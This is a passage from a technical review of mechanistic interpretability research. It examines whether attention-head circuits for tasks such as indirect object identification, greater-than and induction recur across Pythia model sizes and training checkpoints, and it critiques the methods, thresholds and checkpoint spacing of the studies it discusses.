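| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the 1.4B model, circuits found for different bands overlap by only 0.366, but two circuits found for the same band overlap by only 0.385, and a circuit found for one band works nearly as well on the others. The low overlap between bands therefore does not show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. In models above 70M, the connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99 per cent of the accuracy lost by keeping only the connections common to all five. Those common to all five include most of the familiar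 route from previous-token heads to induction heads.

An intervention on the full models supports the same conclusion. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a run on another. In models of 160M and above, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

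Another of Makou and colleagues' measures is less convincing. They report that "band-specific" connections help other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own. But adding these connections closes the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit, while a separate analysis found that connections unique to one band add almost nothing. The added connections therefore probably included many that several bands share, which would make the high transfer unsurprising. Transfer in the 1.4B model was also uneven, which the table's averages don't show. Circuits found on common words reached only 72 per cent accuracy on rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words reached 92 per cent on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The main mechanism seems to be shared, but the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

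The result also depends on what a test counts as part of the circuit. When Makou and colleagues kept only the core, meaning the connections common to all conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection of any component in the core. A claim that the core is sufficient could fail the first test and pass the second, so anyone making that claim has to specify which test applies.

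A method that always found shared mechanisms would be useless, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two routes to an answer. One cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used separate components for the two routes. When the researchers applied the method to these six, the parts specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

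The study shows why matching connections is the wrong standard. Repeated searches in one 1.4B model agree on so few connections that low agreement between two models is weak evidence of a difference. Across sizes, there is no natural way to pair connections, since the 70M model has 1,324 and the 410M model has 80,581. The study compares circuits within each model, so it doesn't show that different Pythia sizes share a mechanism.

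But low overlap sometimes reflects a real difference. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of a single task. For indirect object identification (IOI), all three models tested had some pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. A claim about "the IOI circuit" should therefore name the sentence templates it covers, and researchers should use a transfer test to decide whether two circuits count as the same.

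In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare models without matching their parts or describing their algorithms. They alter components outside one model's circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged, and then test whether the original's internal representations are closer to the altered copy's or to a second model's. The two models score near 1 if each outcome is equally common, and 0 if the altered copy is always closer. On IOI, pairs of models within the two families tested, Pythia and GPT-2, scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their representations differ even if they used the same algorithm. Comparing them on a task that both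 are known to solve in the same way would help rule this out.

### From a loose claim to a testable one

A study of GPT-2 small might report that "head 5 of layer 5 is an induction head, which lets the model learn from context." Testing this claim in another model requires first specifying what "learn from context" means. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models and found that the phrase covers at least two things. One is accuracy on a task after reading ten worked examples. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the heads that carry a summary of the task reduced this accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. The other is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads mattered more for this in models above 345 million parameters. The original claim could therefore pass or fail depending on which meaning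 was intended. Specifying a narrower behaviour, such as continuing a repeated random sequence, avoids the ambiguity.

The rest of the test could look like this. The cut-offs are illustrative, but the researcher should set them on GPT-2 small before scoring any other model.

1. **Functional score.** Yin and Steinhardt show the model 50 random tokens twice. They measure how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token that followed it in the first, averaged over 1,000 sequences. In this set-up the right token is always 49 positions back, so a head that always looked 49 positions back would get a perfect score without matching anything. Varying the length of the sequence prevents this. The head's output must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.
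2. **Threshold.** A head passes if its attention score is at least 0.4, compared with about 0.013 for a head that spreads its attention evenly. The model's best score must also beat the best score in at least 95 per cent of searches on sequences whose second half is unrelated to the first.
3. **Causal test.** The researcher replaces the outputs of all passing heads with their averages and measures the loss of accuracy on the second copy. Ablating them together reduces the risk that one induction head covers for another.
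4. **Random-head baseline.** The researcher repeats the ablation with 100 random sets of other heads, matching the number of heads taken from each layer. Rivière and Trott also took their control heads from the same layers as their targets, because the effect of an ablation can depend on the layer.

The claim then becomes: "Every Pythia model that continues repeated random sequences with at least 80 per cent accuracy has heads that pass the functional test. Ablating them removes at least a quarter of that accuracy, and does more damage than ablating at least 95 of the 100 random sets." It fails if any model that reaches 80 per cent has no passing heads, or if ablating its passing heads falls short of either threshold.

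The accuracy requirement keeps a model that cannot do the task from counting as a counterexample. Pythia-70M, for example, got only 30 to 67 per cent right on the copying task that Makou and colleagues used, and might well be excluded. If heads pass the functional test but ablating them has little effect, the researcher can still report that the attention pattern recurs, but not that the model depends on it.

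## Testing a circuit at every size: the Pythia study of four tasks

Tigges and colleagues presented the first large test of whether circuits recur across model sizes at NeurIPS in 2024. Earlier research on how mechanisms develop had mostly used toy models or small models of a different type. They measured how well Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters did four simple tasks during training, and searched for the circuit behind each task in models with up to 2.8 billion. Their main result is that every model size from 160 million to 2.8 billion performs indirect object identification (IOI) in broadly the same steps, although the attention heads that carry out those steps can change during training.

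### The tasks and their corrupted inputs

For each task, the researchers needed inputs with a clear right answer, a measure of how strongly the model prefers that answer, and a corrupted version of each input that leads to a different answer. They chose four tasks that even small models can do, all from earlier interpretability work.

| Task | Example input | Right answer | Corrupted input | Measure | Examples used |
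|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | "Mary" replaces the second "John" | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | "Mary" replaces "Paul" | logit of "he" minus logit of "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number from 33 to 99 | "1701" replaces "1732" | probability of 33 to 99 minus probability of 00 to 32 | 200 |
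| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "The key on the cabinet" | probability of verbs that agree minus probability of verbs that don't | 200 |

The last two tasks have several right answers, which is why their measures add up probabilities instead of comparing two logits.

The corrupted input determines what counts as part of the circuit. In the greater-than task, both versions mention a war and the same century, so components that process only those words give nearly the same output on both and get low scores. For IOI, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changed the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". The corrupted sentence then repeats no name, so a component that only signals a repetition would count as part of the circuit. It would not count under Tigges and colleagues' version, where both inputs repeat a name. Two studies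 could therefore find different IOI circuits in the same model just because they corrupted the sentences differently.

### Finding the smallest circuit that does the task

An edge is a connection from one component to a later one. Measuring its importance exactly means patching it with its value from the corrupted input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching them one at a time takes at least that many runs of the model. Repeating that for four tasks, several sizes and 154 checkpoints would take far too long.

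Tigges and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a method that Hanna and colleagues developed to estimate the effect of every edge in a few runs. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the simplest estimate is

change in loss ≈ (*z*′ − *z*) · *g*

where *z* is *u*'s output on the normal input, *z*′ is its output on the corrupted input, and *g* is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as *v*'s input changes. The loss here is the task measure with its sign reversed.

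This estimate fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose *v* has only one input, and the model's preference for the right answer rises steadily from 0 to 1 as this input moves halfway from its corrupted value to its normal value, then stays at 1. Patching the edge would remove the whole preference, but the gradient at the normal input is 0, so the estimate is 0 too. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and normal inputs. With five evenly spaced points, the gradient is 2 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1.

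The search for a circuit then works as follows:

1. Score every edge.
2. Build a circuit of a given size from the edges with the highest absolute scores. Using absolute scores keeps edges that work against the right answer as well as those that support it.
3. Run the model on the normal inputs while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted input.
4. If the circuit keeps at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance, try a smaller one, and otherwise try a larger one. The search starts with a range from one edge to 5 per cent of all edges.

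Anyone repeating this should define the 80 per cent precisely. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on normal inputs and −4 on corrupted ones. Eighty per cent of 4 is 3.2, but Hanna and colleagues measure performance from the corrupted score upwards, so a circuit reaches their 80 per cent at 2.4 and could be smaller. The search also assumes that adding edges improves performance. That may not hold if some edges work against the right answer, so the search may not find the smallest possible circuit.

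The scoring method has a known weakness on IOI. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built with it levelled off at about 60 per cent of the full model's logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 80 per cent. That test used a different model and corruption, so Pythia may behave differently. But if the scores rank some important edges too low, the search must add extra edges to reach 80 per cent, and the circuit will look larger than it is. Exact patching on a few checkpoints of a small model would be a useful check.

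### Checking that the algorithm is the same

The search identifies components and edges, but not what they do. For IOI, Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm in the fully trained 160M model by hand, going backwards from the output as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 small. They found the same chain, from heads that detect the repeated name through S-inhibition heads to name-mover heads.

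One clear difference from GPT-2 small is that Pythia's circuit also relies on copy-suppression heads, which attend to earlier words and lower the logits of those the model already predicts. These heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small because they lower the logit of the right name, but they help in Pythia because they mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, which appears twice in the sentence.

At each checkpoint, the analysis included a head only if it scored above 10 per cent on the test for its role and ablating it reduced the logit difference. The test for name-movers is the copy score, the share of names for which the head's output would put the same name among the model's five most likely next tokens. The 10 per cent threshold is very low for this test. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that name-mover heads scored above 95 per cent, and they reported only that the average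 head scored "less than 20%". An ordinary head might well pass, so the ablation criterion probably excludes more heads than the 10 per cent threshold does.

The researchers then measured how much of each step goes through heads with the expected role:

share = effect of the heads with the expected role ÷ effect of all heads that feed into the step

Suppose that ablating the name-mover and copy-suppression heads changes the logit difference by 3, and that the effects of all heads acting directly on the output add up to 4. The share is then 75 per cent. Path patching measures these effects by changing what one head sends along a chosen route while holding the other heads fixed.

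| Step | Heads that count | How a head qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | name-mover and copy-suppression heads | a score above 10 per cent for copying or for copy suppression |
| Directing the name-mover heads | S-inhibition heads | removing its signal about position lowers the logit difference and shifts the name-movers' attention from the right name to the wrong one |
| Informing the S-inhibition heads | induction and duplicate-token heads | an above-average score for either role |

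The researchers computed these shares in models from 160M to 2.8B. They used every checkpoint of the 160M model after the circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. They left out the 70M model because it never learns the task. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. The shares stayed fairly steady through training in every model.

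This is good evidence that the last step recurs. The evidence for the step that detects the repeated name is weaker, because many heads in any model will score above average for one role or the other. A share of 50 per cent also means that heads fitting none of the expected roles account for half of the effect. Repeating the calculation with random sets of heads would show how high the share can get by chance.

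The researchers did this full analysis only for IOI. For greater-than, they tracked induction heads and successor heads, which raise the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". But Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) that attention heads in GPT-2 small only carry the starting year to the end of the sentence. MLPs in the last four layers then raise the probability of later years. Tigges and colleagues did not score MLPs by function because researchers know too little about what MLPs do in general, so they left the comparison itself, the central part of the greater-than algorithm, largely untested across sizes. For the other two tasks, they confirmed only that the tasks depend mostly on MLPs in Pythia too.

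### What stayed the same and what changed

The timing was similar across sizes. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models began to do the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Successor heads formed at around the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. The agreement is only approximate, since that range is fourfold and Pythia's checkpoints at this stage are 2 billion tokens apart. But the whole range falls within the first 3 per cent of training, so the models learn these tasks in the same early period.

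The curves behind these results plot the total score of all the heads in a circuit, rescaled within each model. So they can show when a role appears, but not whether it is stronger in a larger model.

Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely fell, and all but the 70M model tended to finish at about the same level. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. All the models above 160M learned the greater-than task at roughly the same rate. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models were about as slow as the 160M model.

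Nobody knows why the two largest models were slower. They had the lowest peak learning rate, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the 2.8B model's rate was only about half the 410M model's, yet both learned quickly. A reported fault in the starting weights of the 6.9B and 12B models, if real, might also have contributed. Tigges and colleagues did not search for circuits in these two models because of the computation required, so we can't tell from their results whether name-mover heads formed late or the models used a different method.

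The roles of individual heads were much less stable than the algorithm. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head lost that role near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took it on more strongly. Performance stayed level throughout. A researcher who studied only the finished model would have identified different heads from one who studied only the checkpoint at 20 billion tokens, but both would have described much the same algorithm.

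The 160M model, the smallest that learned IOI, has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. The measured shares could not show this because they count induction and duplicate-token heads together. The algorithm therefore recurs at 160M if it is described as detecting the repeated name, but not if it is described as using duplicate-token heads to do so.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.6 for gendered pronouns, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than, though each correlation is based on only a few models. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads share each role in a larger model. But they averaged circuit size over all checkpoints, including those from before the models could do the tasks, and the IOI figure includes the 70M model, which can't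 do IOI. Those circuit sizes should be left out, because a circuit can't explain how a model does a task if the model can't do it.

Circuit components changed less over training in the larger models than in the 70M and 160M ones. Noise in the search could account for part of that difference. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used the same scoring method on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters. They resampled the sentences 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. On average, two circuits from the same model shared only 56 per cent of the edges found in either. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2, the opposite of the trend within Pythia.

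The problem is probably less severe for Pythia than that instability suggests. In one of the Llama models, the IOI circuits were tiny and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of inputs, so they were poor explanations from the start. The Pythia study prevents this by requiring circuits to retain 80 per cent of the full model's performance. But 70 sentences is a small sample, and a slight change in score can move edges near the cut-off into or out of a circuit. Running the search on several samples of sentences at one checkpoint would show how much the circuits vary when the model stays the same.

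The results for the 2.8B model need one more check because of the faulty files. Tigges and colleagues' curves show the model's abilities developing over training, so the team cannot have used the files in which every checkpoint held the same weights. They could still have used files that contained the deduplicated model, in which case the largest circuits came from a model trained on different data.

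### What later work adds

Some later results support the study. Trott found that previous-token heads form at about the same time in four Pythia sizes, and Sun and Toneva found that Pythia models represent IOI in fairly similar ways. Other results are harder to reconcile with the study.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. Xu selected groups of heads in three models by their attention patterns, ablated each group, and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads in the same layers. In Pythia-1B, ablating the five heads that looked most like name-movers raised IOI accuracy by 7 percentage points. Ablating random heads raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so the apparent name-movers had no clear effect. Ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 33 points, and ablating the previous-token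 heads lowered it by 82 points.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that name-mover heads write the answer, because the two studies measured different things. Xu selected heads by where they attend and did not test what they copy, so the group may have included heads that suppress the right name. Xu's ablations also let later heads respond, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, whereas path patching measures what a head contributes when nothing else changes. A head can therefore contribute much of the answer in normal operation without being necessary for it. When Xu ablated the apparent name-movers and the S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model came to prefer the wrong name. That is a larger effect than the separate ablations would suggest, as one would expect if other heads can partly compensate for the loss of either group.

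Xu's result for induction heads is more awkward, because ablating them lowered Pythia-1B's score on IOI by only 1 point. Duplicate-token heads may carry the signal in that model instead, but this needs testing. Xu's results also warrant some caution. In the baseline for GPT-2 small, the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one only 57 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent, so something probably went wrong in Xu's test of that model.

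Xu's evidence on greater-than supports a shared mechanism. Ablating five heads in Pythia-1B that attend from the end of the sentence to the starting year cut accuracy by 69 points, while ablating random heads had no effect. This matches the role of attention heads in GPT-2 small's circuit. The equivalent heads mattered much less in the two OLMo models Xu tested. Ablating them reduced accuracy by about 5 points in OLMoE. In OLMo-1B, it reduced accuracy by less than 1 point, though it weakened the model's preference for later years. Agreement within Pythia may therefore not extend to other model families.

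In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) extends the IOI test to Pythia-6.9B and questions whether circuits grow with model size. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until 80 per cent of the logit difference was gone. This took five heads at 160M, two at 1.4B and three at 6.9B. But the number of heads that must be removed to break a behaviour can stay small even as the number needed to produce it grows.

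Two results also suggest a problem with Venkatesh's set-up. The 160M model did worse than chance at continuing repeated random sequences, although Makou and colleagues found circuits in it that got 92 per cent right on a similar copying task. The logit difference in favour of the right name was also small, at 0.41 for the 1.4B model, compared with 4.0 for the 1B model in Xu's test. Venkatesh's results are therefore weak evidence against a trend in circuit size.

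The choice of sentences also affects how far an IOI circuit can be trusted. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared sentences that put the giver's name first in the opening clause with sentences that put it second. In one of the models tested, the circuit found on giver-first sentences kept 93 per cent of performance on giver-second ones, but the circuit found on giver-second sentences kept only 54 per cent on giver-first ones. A comparison across sizes should therefore use the same mix of sentence types for every model and report the results for each type.

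### Why easy tasks may favour agreement

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, which makes sense because a model that fails a task has no working mechanism to compare. But this choice excludes abilities that appear only in larger models. If large models use new mechanisms mainly for those abilities, a study of easy tasks will miss those mechanisms and make models of different sizes look more alike than they are.

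In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied a task of this kind. A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an", because the word after the article is "accountant". The model has to work out the noun before it can choose the article. They tested five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article, and only the 14B model chose "an" reliably.

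Hanna and Ameisen looked for features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to one concept. The 14B model had features for the planned word that helped to select the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. The 4B and 8B models had such features too, but far fewer were active when the model got the answer wrong, and strengthening them made the right article much more likely. The smallest models seldom had any active. A researcher who studied only tasks that the 0.6B model can do would have missed this mechanism. But the models from 4B to 14B seem to use the same kind of mechanism, more reliably as size increases, which suggests that agreement across sizes is not limited to the easiest tasks.

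Easy tasks may also allow fewer solutions. A model can hardly do IOI without distinguishing the name that appears twice from the one that appears once, so any two models that succeed will share at least that step. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks, which permit more algorithms, might give different results. And once a small model performs as well as a large one, a better method can improve performance only slightly, so training is less likely to replace the simple one.

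The difficulty of a task can change the circuit even within one model. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) studied a task in which the model should follow "Alice" with "walks" and "Alice and Bob" with "walk". A small part of the network was enough for the basic version, but more complex versions needed substantially more of it. A circuit found on the easiest version of a task may therefore be only the part that all models share.

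The training data may be another reason for the similar timing. Tigges and colleagues cite a theory that models learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training data. All Pythia models read the same text in the same order, so by any given step they would have needed a common skill equally often. If the theory is right, the models learn these tasks at the same time partly because the tasks rely on common patterns, and rarer skills might show larger differences between sizes. The researchers found that learning speed also levels off with size on four harder benchmarks of science questions and common sense. But they measured only accuracy on those benchmarks, so this doesn't show that the mechanisms are shared.

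A better test would add tasks on which performance keeps improving with size. For each task, a researcher could compare the mechanism in the smallest model that succeeds with those in all the larger models. If the same steps appear in every model, the choice of easy tasks probably made little difference. If the mechanisms differ more than they do for IOI, the agreement that Tigges and colleagues found applies mainly to simple, common skills.

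## Following a mechanism through training

A circuit found in a finished model may have formed at any point in training. A series of checkpoints can show when it formed, whether it was there before the behaviour it supposedly causes, and whether other components later took over its function. If the model could do a task before the circuit formed, the circuit is not the original source of that ability, even if ablating it after training greatly reduces performance.

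### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues made the best-known measurement of this kind. At each training checkpoint, they scored every attention head for induction and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, both rose abruptly at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The drop in loss grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which is equivalent to making the correct token about 1.5 times as probable. The drop then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

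Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of some third change, such as the model learning to pass information between layers. The researchers therefore changed when the heads could form. A head attends most to positions whose vectors, called keys, best match a vector at the current token. They mixed each key with the one before it:

new key at position *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1

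where training sets *s*, between 0 and 1, for each head. The key at "sat" now carries information about "cat", so a single layer can do what normally takes two. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which they otherwise lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. Ablating heads in a finished model could not have shown this, because it tests only what the model needs at that point.

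The timing is much more precise for small models than for large ones. The small models have 200 snapshots, one every 50 steps. The large models have at most 15, with the step number roughly doubling each time, so the snapshots nearest the change are at about 2.1 billion tokens and at 4.3 billion or later. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that two changes are more likely to coincide by chance with so few snapshots. They also give a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models, which only partly overlaps with their headline figure.

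### Three models with a billion parameters

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu reports using ten checkpoints of each model, but the published schedule lists nine for Pythia 1B, nine for OLMo 1B and eight for OLMoE. Each test sequence contains random tokens, with a pair A B appearing once and A appearing again at the end. Xu counts a head as an induction head if, at the second A, it attends to B at least 50 times as much as it attends to other positions on average.

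Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. The cut-off for these heads was 30 times the average.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| A tenth of all heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
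| End of training | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |

Xu concludes that sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in the two OLMo models, counted in tokens. The order is convincing for OLMo 1B, where only 7 per cent of heads were sinks at 117 billion tokens, long after the induction heads had formed. The size of the gap is much less certain. OLMo 1B got its third induction head somewhere between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and reached the point where half of its heads were sinks somewhere between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 26. In OLMoE, the ratio also depends on how many heads must be sinks before sinks count as formed. It is 21 if the threshold is half of the heads, but only 2 if it is a tenth.

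The induction heads changed during training. Xu took the first checkpoint at which any heads passed the test and compared those heads with the ones that passed at the end. Only about a third of the heads in either set were in both (0.33 in Pythia and OLMo 1B, 0.29 in OLMoE). The sets are very small, with only three or four heads in the final circuits, so one head makes a large difference to these figures. In OLMo 1B, the overlap was low only because new heads joined, and none of the early ones left. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely, falling from about 160 times the average to 3 times or less.

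Sometimes a head that stopped passing the test still mattered. In Pythia, three early induction heads became sinks, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points at the early checkpoint but had no effect at the end. In OLMoE, however, one early induction head became a duplicate-token head, and ablating it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3 points, much more than ablating random heads from the same layer did. Xu suggests that it had moved to a different step of the same circuit. Another OLMoE head, which had never been an induction head but always detected duplicates, also mattered for the task. An attention score for one step of a circuit can therefore miss heads that carry out another step.

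Xu argues that the ability stays stable while the heads behind it change. The accuracy figures don't fit this well. Early in training, ablation lowered accuracy by about 10 points in both Pythia and OLMoE, so each must have scored at least 10 per cent, but by the end accuracy on the test was only 4 to 5 per cent. The models may therefore have lost some of this ability on random sequences. Each model also came from a single training run, and another seed might give different heads and a different overlap.

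### Choosing a clock

Researchers can measure progress through training in steps, in tokens, as a share of the whole run or by the model's loss, and the choice can reverse a comparison. OLMo 1B had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens:

23 billion ÷ 3,048 billion ≈ 0.8 per cent of OLMo 1B's run

23 billion ÷ 300 billion ≈ 8 per cent of Pythia's run

The next table gives the three models' onsets on each clock, along with the last sampled checkpoint that had fewer than three induction heads.

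| Model | Last checkpoint before | First checkpoint with three heads | Step | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.3 billion tokens | 3,000 | 2.1% |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 23 billion | 11,000 | 0.8% |
| OLMoE | none | 20 billion | 5,000 | 0.4% |

Of the three, Pythia is the earliest when measured in tokens but the latest when measured as a share of its training run. Share of the run is a poor way to time early events, because the planned length of a run can affect them only through the learning-rate schedule. It is more useful late in training, when the learning rate falls towards its final value.

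Tokens are the best default measure of training progress for comparing model families, since they show how much text each model has seen. Steps count updates to the weights, so they suit questions about the optimiser or the learning rate. They are a poor substitute for tokens when batch sizes differ, as with OLMoE, which processes about 4 million tokens per step, and Pythia, which processes about 2 million. Comparing models at equal loss shows whether a mechanism appears when they reach the same level of skill. This requires testing every model on the same text and, if their tokenizers differ, converting loss to a value per character or byte.

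OLMoE's onset of 20 billion tokens is only an upper bound, because that is its earliest public checkpoint and at least five heads already passed the test there. The heads could have formed at any point up to then, so we can't tell from these data whether OLMoE developed them before or after OLMo 1B. The missing earlier checkpoints also limit the overlap of 0.29, which compares the final circuit with the circuit at 20 billion tokens. That circuit may already have changed since it formed.

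The figure of 6 billion tokens for Pythia is also too late, because Xu's main comparison skips from step 512 to step 3,000, although EleutherAI released checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. In a separate calibration at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, Xu found a head that attended to the right token 125 times as much as average. This timing agrees much better with earlier work on Pythia.

### Spacing the checkpoints

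If a mechanism is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, its onset lies somewhere between them. With *n* checkpoints spaced by a constant ratio from *a* to *b* tokens, that ratio is

*r* = (*b* ÷ *a*)^(1 ÷ (*n* − 1))

With ten checkpoints spaced by a constant ratio over the whole of Pythia's run, from 2 million to 300 billion tokens, each checkpoint has seen 3.7 times as many tokens as the one before. If the first is at 0.5 billion tokens instead, the ratio falls to 2.0. A good plan is to make one coarse pass like this and then measure every available checkpoint in the interval where the score rises. If the released checkpoints are still too far apart, someone has to retrain the model and save it more often, as teys7007 did for Pythia-160M.

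Studies of mechanisms that might disappear should use evenly spaced checkpoints in the second half of a run, with extra ones before and after any change in the data or the learning rate, because checkpoints spaced by a constant ratio leave large gaps late in training.

Sparse sampling can make a change look sudden. In OLMo 1B, the sinks' share rose from 7 to 70 per cent between two of Xu's checkpoints, which Xu calls a sharp transition, in contrast to a gradual rise in OLMoE. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire run, and a steady rise would have produced the same two numbers. Xu attributes the contrast to OLMoE's architecture, reasoning that both models trained on the same web corpus, DCLM. That claim about the corpus should be checked against the models' documentation, because a difference in data could also explain the contrast.

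Several checks help to separate a sudden change from a gradual one:

- **Add checkpoints inside the interval.** A sudden change stays within a narrow part of it, while a gradual one spreads out. At least three checkpoints should fall during the change before anyone describes its shape.
- **Use a continuous measure.** Accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Barez and colleagues note that this explains some reported jumps in ability but not all, since some also appear in continuous measures.
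- **Plot each head separately.** Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and the sharp change came from their combined effect.
- **Check the training schedule.** Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* reports a fairly sudden shift in the distribution of Pythia's attention weights near step 20,000, at every size tested. It suggests that the learning-rate warm-up might end there. Pythia's warm-up ends near step 1,430, so that explanation is probably wrong, but it would be a serious concern for induction heads, which form at about that time.

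The numerical format can also matter early in training. Xu had to run Pythia's early checkpoints in 32-bit precision because some attention values were too small for a 16-bit format, which made the scores undefined. Xu did not have to change the cut-off for these checkpoints. When Xu scored attention to random positions instead of the correct one, the 99th percentile stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 times the average at all five checkpoints tested.

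### Whether the mechanism comes first

A mechanism that causes a behaviour should form before it or along with it. The clearest example of a circuit forming first is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe how researchers worked out the method that networks had learned for modular addition, then measured its strength at earlier checkpoints. The circuit had grown steadily while accuracy on new examples stayed near chance. Barez and colleagues also warn that almost all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers knew which circuit to look for because they had already studied the finished network, and few have predicted a new ability before it appeared.

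Correlation over training is weak evidence, because many things rise together early on. Rivière and Trott looked for heads whose attention rose along with Pythia's ability to tell word meanings apart. The logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85 per cent of the variation in that ability, so any head that specialised early would have correlated with it. Their correction for testing many heads doesn't solve this. Comparing changes between consecutive checkpoints would be a stricter test, and the ablations they later ran are stricter still.

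Parts of a mechanism can also work long before the model performs the behaviour reliably. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B six pairs of names and tasks and asked which task belonged to one of the names. When the model was wrong, they steered its activations towards the right answer, which corrected 3 per cent of errors at step 1,000, 80 per cent at step 8,000 and 89 per cent at the end of training. Without steering, the model's accuracy rose from 19 to 26 and then 32 per cent. By step 8,000, the later layers could act on the right signal, but the model usually did not produce it unaided. The steered layer differed between checkpoints, which could account for some of the increase in corrected errors.

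The most direct test is to interfere with the mechanism during training. A researcher can start two runs from one checkpoint, suppress the mechanism in one of them and see whether the behaviour appears later than in the other run, or not at all. Chen and colleagues report that suppressing attention to grammatical structure in models that fill in missing words delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows this attention pattern.

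### Mechanisms that fade

A mechanism can also disappear while the model keeps improving on its training data. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labelled images and then one to label. The same character always had the same label, so a model could either copy the label from a matching image in the sequence or memorise each character's label.

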